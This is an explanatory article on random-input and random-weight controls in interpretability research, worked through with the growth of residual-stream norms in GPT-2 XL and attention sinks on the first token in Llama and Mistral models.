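# Random inputs and random weights as controls for anomalies inside neural networks

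## How the two substitutions work and how to read their results

Random-input and random-weight controls help trace an unexpected pattern inside a neural network to its source. A random-input control runs the network on noise instead of natural data such as English text. A random-weight control replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, while keeping its design and the analysis the same. If the pattern remains after either substitution, the network can produce it without the natural data or trained weights that were replaced. Neither test requires training a new network, so both take little computation. Both are used mostly in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

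An anomaly here is an unexpected pattern in a network's internal values that a researcher can express as a number and compare across conditions. For example, the vectors inside a language model may grow longer from layer to layer, or most of its attention may go to the first word of a text, whatever that word is. Such a pattern could come from the text, from training, or from the network's architecture, and examining the pattern alone rarely shows which.

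### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. Its parameters are the weights, which it multiplies by, and the biases, which it adds. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same after training.

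A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are split more. In the textbook's example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

Developers first fill the weight matrices with random numbers, a step called random initialisation. A training algorithm then runs the network on a huge body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Any ability that the trained model has and the freshly initialised one lacked comes from these adjustments.

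### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a row of $d$ numbers in a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary ($d$ was 512 in the original version). To represent word order, some models add a vector that depends on the token's position, and others adjust the attention computation according to how far apart two tokens are.

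The embedding then goes through a stack of blocks, typically somewhere between 12 and 96 of them, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP. Neither layer overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so there is one running vector per token from the embedding to the last block. Researchers call it the residual stream, a picture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If the rows of $X$ are the residual streams entering a block and the rows of $H$ are the ones leaving it, then

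$$O = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad H = O + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(O)).$$

Layer normalisation (LN) takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries from each entry, and divides by their standard deviation. The usual version then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Before the gain and offset, the vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). So the attention layer and the MLP receive no direct information about how long the residual stream vector has become.

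Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads working side by side, and each head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three weight matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the left-to-right models that people use as language models, the head's output for token $i$ is a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

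$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for a given token add to 1 even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant to it.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feedforward layer) processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The original transformer used a function that turns negative numbers into zero. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

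### Four combinations of weights and inputs

For a given network design, every activation depends on the weights and the input, and so does any number that summarises activations. An anomaly is therefore a statistic $T(\text{weights}, \text{inputs})$, which has no value for a network without inputs. One example is the average length of the residual stream at layer 40 divided by its average length at layer 10, both averaged over a few hundred texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found meaningful-looking signals in a dead fish. It likewise defines its test statistic for a network together with a distribution of inputs.

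With two kinds of weights and two kinds of inputs there are four values to measure. Four patterns have a fairly clear reading.

| Trained weights, real inputs | Trained weights, random inputs | Random weights, real inputs | Random weights, random inputs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | present | architecture, initialisation or the metric itself |
| present | present | absent | absent | training, with no natural input needed |
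| present | absent | present | absent | structure in the input, passing through |
| present | absent | absent | absent | learned weights responding to natural input |

An anomaly that appears in all four cells requires neither trained weights nor natural inputs. Sometimes the metric alone accounts for it. Suppose the metric is the average share of attention on the first token, and a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it in a four-token text. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself all of its attention. The other three tokens give it 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The average is 0.52, so the first token gets more than half of the attention even though the head weights all available tokens equally. This result follows from the left-to-right rule, so any network that obeys the rule can show it.

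If an anomaly appears with trained weights but not with random ones, regardless of the input, this suggests that training caused it. A large learned bias would produce this pattern, because the network adds its biases whatever the input text.

The third row of the table may be the least intuitive, since one might expect random weights to scramble everything. They don't. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a short algebraic reason. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a mixture of some underlying signals $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ is the mixing matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiply by any weight matrix $W$ and the result is

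$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which is a mixture of the same signals with a different mixing matrix. The argument is exact only for a single multiplication, and the nonlinear parts of a network complicate it. But a transformer also carries each embedding forward by plain addition. And even an untrained embedding matrix assigns the word "the" the same vector every time it occurs, so the repetitions and word frequencies of real text can reach the last layer of a network that has learned nothing.

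If the anomaly appears only with both trained weights and real inputs, the natural explanation is that the network learned to respond to something in its training text, which the current input also contains. The four cells do not prove this explanation, but they do rule out simpler ones.

If the anomaly is missing only when the random network runs on noise, then either learned weights or natural text is enough to produce it. If it is missing only when the trained network runs on noise, the first explanation to consider is that the noise could have put the network into a state that hides the anomaly. If it appears in the trained network on text and in the random network on noise, but in neither of the other two combinations, a sensible causal explanation is hard to find, and an error in the scale of the random weights is more likely than a discovery.

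### Measuring the interaction

Real measurements seldom come out as present or absent. A standard formula from the statistics of experiments with two factors puts a number on how far the effect of training depends on the input:

$$I = T(\text{trained}, \text{real}) - T(\text{trained}, \text{random}) - T(\text{random}, \text{real}) + T(\text{random}, \text{random})$$

The first two terms give the effect of real input in the trained network. The last two subtract the effect of real input in the random network. If the two effects are equal, $I$ is zero.

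For example, if the four values in the formula were 12, 11, 2 and 1, in that order, then $I = 12 - 11 - 2 + 1 = 0$. Training raises $T$ by 10 on both text and noise, while real input adds only 1 in either network, so almost all of this anomaly comes from training. If the second value were 2 instead of 11, then $I = 12 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 9$. Training alone and real input alone each add 1 to the baseline of 1, so adding their effects would predict 3 for the trained network on real text. The measured value is 12, and the other 9 appear only when learned weights and real input are combined.

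$I$ is useful only alongside the four numbers it is calculated from, because the source of an anomaly can't be determined from a value of zero. For example, $I$ is also zero when all four cells are 12, and in that case the anomaly depends on neither training nor text.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale of $T$. Suppose the cells are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The formula gives an interaction of 6, but on a logarithmic scale the interaction is $\log 12 - \log 4 - \log 3 + \log 1 = 0$, because training multiplies $T$ by 4 on both real inputs (from 3 to 12) and random ones (from 1 to 4). Logarithms are probably the better choice for anything that compounds over layers.

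If the four cells are independent and have the same standard error, the standard error of $I$ is twice that of one cell, so a small interaction takes more data to detect than a small difference in one cell. Random weights add another source of variation, because every draw is a different network. The result from a single draw may be a fluke, but several draws give a spread that a researcher can use to compute a p-value for the trained network.

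### Two meanings of "data"

The common question of whether an anomaly comes from the data or the weights is ambiguous, because "data" can mean the text the network is processing now or the text it learned from, and the training text has already shaped the weights. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that learns to predict "flowers" after a phrase about roses, dahlias and peonies has learned that those things are flowers. That fact stays in the weights when someone later runs the model on gibberish.

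A random-input control removes the structure of the current input but leaves the trained weights unchanged. If a model's attention still concentrates on the first token when the tokens are random, the pattern does not depend on the current input text. It may still depend on the training data, since training on different text might have produced weights without the pattern.

Random weights remove the influence of the training text, but also of everything else about training, including the loss function, the optimisation algorithm and the number of training steps. If an anomaly vanishes with random weights, training was necessary for it, but the control doesn't show which part of training was responsible. Finding that out means training more networks with one part changed each time, which takes far more computation than either substitution. If a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved midway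 through training) is available, examining it takes less computation and can show when the pattern appeared, though not why.

### Kinds of random input

The mildest kind of noise is a sequence of random tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) draw each token uniformly from the model's vocabulary. The tokens have their proper embeddings and the usual positions, but the sequence has no grammar or topic. It also loses the word frequencies of ordinary text. "The" is no more likely to be drawn than a fragment of a rare surname, so most of the sequence consists of tokens that seldom occur in text. Shuffling the tokens of a real document would keep the frequencies and destroy only the order.

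Gu and colleagues also construct sequences by drawing a single token and repeating it throughout. This removes the variety that random tokens still have, so only position can distinguish one place in the sequence from another. The test is therefore useful for an anomaly that seems tied to a particular position.

In a harsher condition, Heap and colleagues keep a trained model's blocks but replace each input embedding with independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They draw a new vector for every occurrence of a token, so two instances of the same word have unrelated vectors. This removes both token identity and the learned geometry in which similar words have similar vectors.

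A standard Gaussian vector with 512 entries has a length of about $\sqrt{512} \approx 23$, which may be much longer or shorter than a model's real embeddings. Layer normalisation removes this difference from the first attention layer's input, but the residual stream keeps it. If the starting vector is far too long, the same block output changes its direction less than usual. Rescaling the noise to the typical length of a real embedding avoids this.

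Another option is to feed Gaussian vectors, each normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, straight into one layer, such as the MLP of block 30. This bypasses the earlier blocks, so the output reflects that layer's own weights. The weakness is that residual-stream vectors in a working model have favoured directions, to which the layer's weights adapted during training. Gaussian noise is therefore an off-distribution input, and the size of the output may be unusual for that reason alone.

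### Kinds of random weights

A network with random weights serves as a null model because it certainly lacks the learned mechanism under study. Researchers analyse it in the same way as the trained network to see what the analysis returns when that mechanism is absent. Random networks come in several forms, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that different null models are suited to different questions.

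The purest form of the random-weights control is the step-0 model, the network as it stood after initialisation. Anyone can download one for the Pythia models, a family of open language models whose developers published saved copies from before and during training. A step-0 model contains no trace of the training text. As Heap and colleagues point out, its weights may also differ in overall size from the trained model's, because that size can change a good deal in training. If an anomaly appears in the trained model but not at step 0, the reason could be what the trained weights encode or how large they are.

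Heap and colleagues use a matched re-randomisation. For each trained weight matrix, they compute the mean and variance of its entries, then fill a new matrix of the same shape with Gaussian numbers that have that mean and variance. This preserves the scale of each matrix but removes its learned arrangement. Because training produced that scale, the re-randomised network still carries some effect of training, unlike a step-0 model, so it is worth running both controls. An anomaly that is absent at step 0 but present after matched re-randomisation probably needs only the scale of the trained weights.

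Random weights with the same mean and variance as the originals can still differ from them in other ways, such as how much they stretch particular directions. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can have equal numbers of +1 and −1 entries, with every row a copy of one pattern or its negative. Such a matrix stretches vectors along one direction by a factor of 1,000 and maps every perpendicular vector to zero. A Gaussian matrix with the same mean and variance stretches no direction by much more than $2\sqrt{1000} \approx 63$. Trained matrices are less extreme than this example, but if an anomaly depends on a few strongly amplified directions, matched re-randomisation will remove it even though the average size of the weights has not changed.

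Some researchers re-randomise the blocks and keep the trained embeddings. Heap and colleagues have a variant that also keeps the trained unembedding matrix, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar one. The input still carries the learned similarities between words, and the random blocks may pass many of them along. This control is suitable for testing a claim that the blocks compute something beyond what the embeddings already contain, but not a claim that training had no role, because the embeddings are themselves trained.

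Re-randomising only one block narrows the search further. If the anomaly disappears, that block was involved, but it may not have created the anomaly. Every later block now receives vectors unlike those it adapted to, so the anomaly may have disappeared because one of those blocks stopped working. Measuring $T$ directly after the re-randomised block, as well as at the end of the network, helps to distinguish these two cases.

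A milder control than these swaps keeps the weights and applies a random rotation to the residual stream at the layer under study. The rotation preserves vector lengths and the angles between vectors, and destroys only the vectors' alignment with particular coordinates. An anomaly in the lengths will be unchanged, while one concentrated in a few fixed coordinates will spread across all of them.

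## Activation norms that grow with depth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 two interpretability researchers used noise to look for the source of a steady growth in the norm (length) of residual stream vectors in GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 48 layers, and its residual stream vectors have 1,600 entries. The researchers ran dozens of short texts through it, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble the model's training data, and recorded the norm of each token's vector at every layer. From layer 5 to layer 41, the average norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, for a total factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$. They excluded the first token from the averages because its norm followed a quite different curve.

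Most of the other open models they measured also had long stretches of exponential growth. In the smallest GPT-2 models the growth was faster than exponential, and in some of the Pythia models the norm fell again in the last couple of layers.

Later work mostly reports variance instead of norm. For a vector whose $d$ entries have mean zero, the norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation, so when the norm grows by 4.5%, the variance grows by 9.2%.

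### Why layer normalisation makes the growth puzzling

Without layer normalisation, we would expect the norm of the residual stream to grow exponentially with depth. If the attention pattern stays fixed, a head's output is proportional to its input, so doubling the stream's norm doubles the norm of what the head adds. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives exponential growth for a transformer with no normalisation. If the weight matrices preserve variance and each layer's output is only weakly correlated with the stream, every layer multiplies the stream's variance by $1 + c$ for some positive $c$.

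GPT-2 XL normalises the input to every attention layer and MLP (a design called pre-norm), so a given layer adds the same output whether the residual stream has length 100 or 490, as long as its direction is the same. Even so, the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs grew roughly in step with the stream, although the attention outputs seemed to fall behind from about layer 30.

Some growth in the outputs was unavoidable, because a layer can lengthen a vector by 4.5% only by adding one at least 4.5% as long. That minimum is enough only if the addition points in the same direction as the original vector. A perpendicular addition has to be $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$ times as long. The real outputs were between these two cases, since treating them as uncorrelated with the stream gave far too little growth and treating them as perfectly aligned with it gave far too much.

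### Two theories and a test with noise

The researchers considered two explanations. The weights theory is that later layers have larger weights, or larger gains in their layer normalisation, and so return larger outputs for an input of the same size. The hidden-property theory is that some property of the residual stream's direction changes with depth, survives normalisation and makes the outputs larger. Their candidate for this property was the number of features, meaning separate pieces of information, in the vector.

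For example, suppose features are perpendicular directions, and for each feature with a strength above 0.3, an MLP writes a vector of length 1 in its own new direction. An input with one feature at strength 1 and an input with four features, each at strength 0.5, both have length 1, but their outputs have lengths 1 and $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If the stream accumulates features through the network, the outputs can therefore grow even though all the layers have weights of the same size.

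Feeding every layer random vectors from the same distribution can distinguish between the theories. With ordinary text, a later layer differs from an earlier one in both its weights and its inputs. With the random vectors, no property of the input, including the number of features, increases with depth, so if the outputs still grow from layer to layer, the growth must come from the weights.

For attention, the researchers could do this without drawing any noise. Apart from choosing which tokens to attend to, a head multiplies a token's vector by its value matrix and then by an output matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Call the product of the two matrices $W$. If the entries of $x$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the cross terms vanish and

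$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_j W_{ij}x_j\Bigr)^2 = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 = \|W\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$, is the typical length of an attention head's output when its input is random noise. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, and their Frobenius norms rose with depth at about the same rate as the norms of the real attention outputs. The biases contributed little except in the final layers. The researchers had folded the layer normalisation gains into the matrices, so some of this growth may come from the gains.

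An MLP contains a nonlinear function, so no single matrix norm describes it. The researchers instead fed random Gaussian vectors, each normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, into every MLP and measured the output norms. From layer 30 to layer 43, these norms grew at the same rate as they did on real text. This is good evidence for the weights theory, but it covers only part of the effect. Growth from layer 5 to layer 41 is a factor of 4.9, and the 11 steps from layer 30 to layer 41 account for a factor of only $1.045^{11} \approx 1.6$.

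### What did not fit

The outputs on noise were much larger than the real ones. For attention, summing the outputs of all 25 heads on one random vector gave a result with five times the norm of the real output. This calculation ignores the attention pattern, and real heads may put much of their weight on tokens that contribute little.

The researchers traced the excess in the MLPs to GPT-2's nonlinear function, the GELU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so a unit counts as active if the input to its GELU is positive. About four times as many units were active on Gaussian noise as on real activations. Far fewer units were active on randomly resampled real residual stream vectors than on noise.

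The Gaussian vectors were off-distribution inputs, which mattered because GPT-2 XL's trained weights and biases keep most MLP units inactive on the vectors they normally receive, but not on noise. The researchers matched the mean and variance of the entries, which fixes the input's length but not its direction.

Another discrepancy was that none of the individual MLP weight norms (for the input matrix, the output matrix and the biases) grew with depth at close to the expected rate. The share of active units did grow, roughly exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, on noise as well as on text. Modest changes in the biases could help explain this growth. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes $w \cdot x + b$ before the GELU, and on Gaussian noise that number is positive with probability $\Phi(b/\|w\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $b$ halves from $-2\|w\|$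 to $-\|w\|$, the probability rises from 2.3% to 16%, so about seven times as many units are active.

The share of active units rose in the early layers. In layers 30 to 43, the growth in activation norms on noise matched the growth on text, but it remained unclear which property of the MLP weights produced the match.

### Why a match on noise counts for more than a mismatch

In the researchers' view, growth at the right rate on noise in the MLP test would be strong evidence for the weights theory, but a lack of such growth would be only weak evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to random-input controls generally.

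If the hidden-property theory is true, outputs on depth-independent noise would grow at 4.5% per layer only by coincidence. If the weights theory is true, a match is likely but far from certain, because noise can push a layer into a state that hides what its weights do on normal inputs. For instance, noise might activate half the units in every MLP, whereas text activates more of them as depth increases. The outputs on noise could then stay flat even though the weights caused the growth on text.

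As an invented example, suppose a match has a probability of 50% under the weights theory and 5% under the hidden-property theory. A match would then multiply the odds in favour of the weights theory by 10. No match would multiply them by $0.50/0.95 \approx 0.53$, roughly halving them.

The excessive size of the outputs weakens the evidence less than it might seem to, because the question was about the rate of growth. If noise inflates the output by the same factor at layer 30 and layer 43, the factor cancels. The choice of layers is a bigger worry. A 48-layer model has many stretches over which two curves could run parallel by chance, so a match over 14 layers is weaker evidence than a match over a range fixed in advance. The attention result eases this worry because it supports the same conclusion and comes from a separate set of weights.

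More realistic inputs would also help. One could feed every MLP the same real residual stream vectors, or Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of real ones. Both keep the input independent of depth and bring it closer to what the layers normally receive, although a vector from layer 10 is still unusual for layer 40.

### What an untrained transformer does

All these tests used trained weights, so they can't show whether training caused the growth or whether any pre-norm transformer would have it. Distinguishing the two requires a test with random weights, and in this case we can predict the result with simple algebra.

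Let $\sigma_\ell^2$ be the variance of the entries of the residual stream after $\ell$ layers. Because of layer normalisation, the size of a layer's output does not depend on the length of the stream. At initialisation every layer also draws its weights from the same distribution, so each output has about the same variance, $c$. If the output is uncorrelated with the stream, the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\ell+1}^2 = \sigma_\ell^2 + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma_\ell^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \ell c.$$

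The variance grows linearly, so the norm grows roughly as a square root. With $\sigma_0^2 = c = 1$, the norm grows by 8% from layer 5 to layer 6 but by only 1.2% from layer 40 to layer 41. In GPT-2 XL, it grew by about 4.5% per layer throughout. Between layers 5 and 41, under the formula, the norm can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{41/5} \approx 2.9$, when $\sigma_0^2$ is zero, but the measured factor was 4.9.

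Correlated outputs would make the norm grow faster, but not exponentially. Even if outputs of equal size all pointed in the same direction, the norm would increase by the same amount at each layer, so it would grow linearly with depth and the variance would grow quadratically. Sustained exponential growth requires the outputs themselves to get larger.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes a direct check on a toy residual stream with 32 layers and 2,048 dimensions, in which Gaussian noise of a fixed size replaces each layer's output. The size of the noise determined almost all of the growth in the activation norm. Growth became rapid once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.7, but the formula has no threshold there. Its slope rises with the square of the standard deviation.

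Real architectures at initialisation behave as the algebra predicts. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived the variances without most of the simplifications above, accounting for repeated tokens and the nonlinear function. They still found linear growth, and measured it in an untrained 192-layer pre-norm transformer running on real text. Their formulas stayed within 10% of the measurements for models of up to 768 layers.

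In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained pre-norm models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters and tracked the same variance through training, using 1,000 text samples. It was roughly linear in depth at initialisation and became exponential in depth as training went on.

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied more than 30 language models, including GPT-2 XL. To test for exponential growth, they took the logarithm of the growth factor at each layer and calculated how much it varied across layers relative to its average. This variation is zero if every layer multiplies the norm by the same factor, and most trained models came close to that. In untrained models, each layer instead moved the vector by about the same distance, as the derivation assumes. During training, the curve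 of norm against depth changed from flattening out to steepening, particularly between layers 5 and 20.

Activation norms grow with depth in both trained and untrained networks, so the growth itself can be put down to architecture. The constant rate of growth, which was the surprising part, appears only after training. Comparing only the norms at layers 5 and 41 would miss this difference, because the norm is larger at layer 41 with or without training.

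A matched re-randomisation of GPT-2 XL, which keeps the scale of each trained matrix, would further narrow down the cause of the growth. If the norms still grew exponentially, larger weights in later layers would be enough to explain it. The MLP weight norms are flat across layers, which suggests that at least the MLPs' contribution to the growth would disappear.

### Norm growth in trained pre-norm models

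In 2023 one of the two researchers found almost no papers on how the residual stream grows from layer to layer. By October 2026, *LayerRoPE* (2026) had described this growth as a well-known phenomenon in pre-norm transformers and listed two families of remedies. One family scales down what enters or leaves each layer, and the other replaces the single residual stream with several streams or with a learned combination of earlier layers.

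The reason training produces the growth is less clear. The researchers' favoured guess was that growth lets a network discard old information. To cancel a vector in the residual stream, a layer has to add its exact negative, which is hard because layer normalisation removes information about the vector's length. It is easier to add larger new vectors that make the old one relatively small.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar argument with numbers. After $L$ independent contributions of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so a later layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. If every layer did this with a perpendicular output, the norm would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ per layer. GPT-2 XL's norm grows by a factor of only 1.045 per layer, so the model can't have been overwriting its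 whole stream at every layer, though a slow fading of old information would be consistent with that rate.

Developers also commonly train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage larger weights. The growth can probably avoid this penalty through the gains of the layer normalisation, which many training set-ups exempt. *Learning in Compact Spaces* also suggests that the growth probably occurs through the gains. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, the length of the stream does very little harm when a pre-norm model computes its output. But it does affect the gradients used to adjust the weights during training.

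The best evidence that the growth depends on the size of the layers' outputs comes from models Kim and colleagues trained with a different design. These models normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the stream, as Google's Gemma 2 does. Because the outputs then have nearly constant variance, the algebra for untrained networks should still hold after training, and the variance in these models did grow far more moderately. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that with normalised outputs the average size of the entries grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically, as long as the learned gains and offsets stay bounded. For ordinary pre-norm models trained with weight decay, their upper bound is exponential, which permits exponential growth but does not show that it happens.

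The same caution applies to *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes the variance of pre-norm models as growing exponentially, but its lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential. In the lemma, each layer multiplies the variance by a factor of the form $1 + 1/\sigma_\ell$. If this factor were exact, each layer would turn $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma^2 + \sigma$, so $\sigma$ would rise by about 1/2 per layer and the variance would grow quadratically, as it would if every layer added an output of the same size in the same direction.

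Sun and colleagues use this growth to explain why removing a deep layer from models such as Llama 2 barely hurts performance. They argue that as the residual stream's norm grows, each deeper layer changes the stream less. But their argument assumes that the constants describing the layers are the same at every depth, whereas in GPT-2 XL the layers' outputs grew along with the stream. A layer that adds a constant fraction of the stream's norm does not lose influence with depth. Layers would lose influence if the stream's variance grew linearly, and Kedia and colleagues use linear growth to explain why deep layers matter so little.

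Sun and colleagues' remedy is to divide the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$. In their experiments on models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, this reduced the variance and improved training. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), however, the same change did not increase the use of later layers on any of three measures. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the variance at the last layer rises with the number of layers in pre-norm models of equal width, as expected under either linear or exponential growth.

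Training does not always make the growth exponential. Kedia and colleagues measured a 48-layer pre-norm model, the same depth as GPT-2 XL. After 100,000 training steps, its variance still grew linearly with depth, close to what their formulas gave for initialisation. It is unclear why this model stayed linear when Kim and colleagues' models did not, but any of the differences in architecture and training set-up could be responsible.

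## Attention concentrated on the first token

The average norms reported for GPT-2 XL exclude the first token because its norm followed a different curve from those of the other tokens. In most trained language models, many attention heads also give much of their weight to the first token of a text, even when it carries little content, such as a comma or "the". Interpretability researchers call this pattern an attention sink.

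Attention sinks usually come with massive activations, in which a few entries of a token's residual stream vector grow several orders of magnitude larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces both patterns through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP of layer 2 adds the extreme values to the first token's vector, the residual stream carries them through the layers in between, and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them by adding nearly opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations as emerging abruptly in one layer.

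Massive activations affect attention through normalisation. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. Rescaling it so that its entries have an average square of 1 reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06 in magnitude. Those small entries held most of the information about which token this was, so different first tokens reach the attention layer as nearly the same vector and produce nearly the same key. During training, a head can learn queries that point towards that key. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens, so the high attention scores come from the angle between query and key. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

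### The sink metric

Gu and colleagues first compute, for each head, the average attention that the $T$ tokens of a text give to the first one. They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \text{share of all heads with } \bar\alpha_1 > \epsilon.$$

They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. For a sink at position $k$, they average over the tokens from $k$ onwards, since earlier tokens can't attend to it.

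A head that spreads its attention evenly would count as having a sink in a four-token text. Its average attention to the first token falls below the threshold from 10 tokens upwards and is only 0.07 at 64 tokens, so even attention would not be counted as a sink at that length.

The metric is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, so it would not change if random input cut a head's average from 0.9 to 0.35. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They picked 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not very sensitive to text length.

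### Natural, random and repeated tokens

Gu and colleagues tried 17 kinds of text, including legal opinions, computer code and emails, and found negligible differences in the metric. They then ran four trained models on random tokens and on a single repeated token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
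| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

On random tokens, at least 70% of the heads in every model still had a sink. The share fell enough in Mistral-7B to suggest that some of the sinks in that model depend on natural text, but most of the pattern doesn't.

On repeated tokens, the sink vanished from three of the four models. The random-token test on Llama 3 8B shows that the sink is not a response to meaningful text, though someone who had run only the repeated-token test could easily have concluded that it was.

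### Why repetition removes the sink

Gu and colleagues prove that the cause is how these models represent position. Llama and Mistral models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. These embeddings add nothing to the token's vector, so if the sequence repeats a single token, all positions start with the same residual stream vector.

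In the first attention layer, every position then has the same value vector $v$. Rotation can change how a head distributes its attention, but the weights still add to 1, so the output for token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j = v\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij} = v.$$

Every token therefore receives the same addition from the attention layer. The MLP applies the same function to each token separately, so all positions still hold the same vector after the first block. The same argument applies to every later block.

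The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens don't affect its vector, and it develops massive activations as usual. All the other tokens have the same vector, so they have massive activations too. The sink disappears because every token is equally suitable as one.

With no position information, token $t$ would give each available token $1/t$ of its attention. For rotary embeddings, Gu and colleagues derive an upper limit of $e^{2\xi}/(e^{2\xi}+t-1)$ on the share any one token receives, where $\xi$ is the product of the lengths of the query and the key. This limit goes to zero as the text gets longer. At the 64th token, however, it is below 0.3 only if $\xi$ is less than about 1.65, so the proof explains the measured zeros in the table but doesn't guarantee them at that length.

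GPT-2 XL adds a different learned vector to the embedding at each position, so its repeated tokens start out different and the proof doesn't apply. In this model, 62% of heads keep their attention sink.

### How a model can recognise the first position

In a rotary model, the first position seems to be recognisable only when the tokens vary, as random tokens do and a single repeated token does not. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this recognition to the rule that tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The first token's attention output is therefore its own value vector, while every later token gets an average of several value vectors. Averaging different vectors tends to produce a shorter one.

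Their simplified model makes this precise. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share a component of size $a$ in one direction, while the rest of each vector points in a random perpendicular direction. For fixed attention weights $p_j$, the attention output $c$ then has the expected squared length

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2.$$

For the first token the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. With $a^2 = 0.2$, a token that divides its attention evenly among 16 tokens has a squared length of $0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25$, so its length is 0.5. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. If all the value vectors are the same, averaging doesn't shorten them, and every token's output is as long as the first token's.

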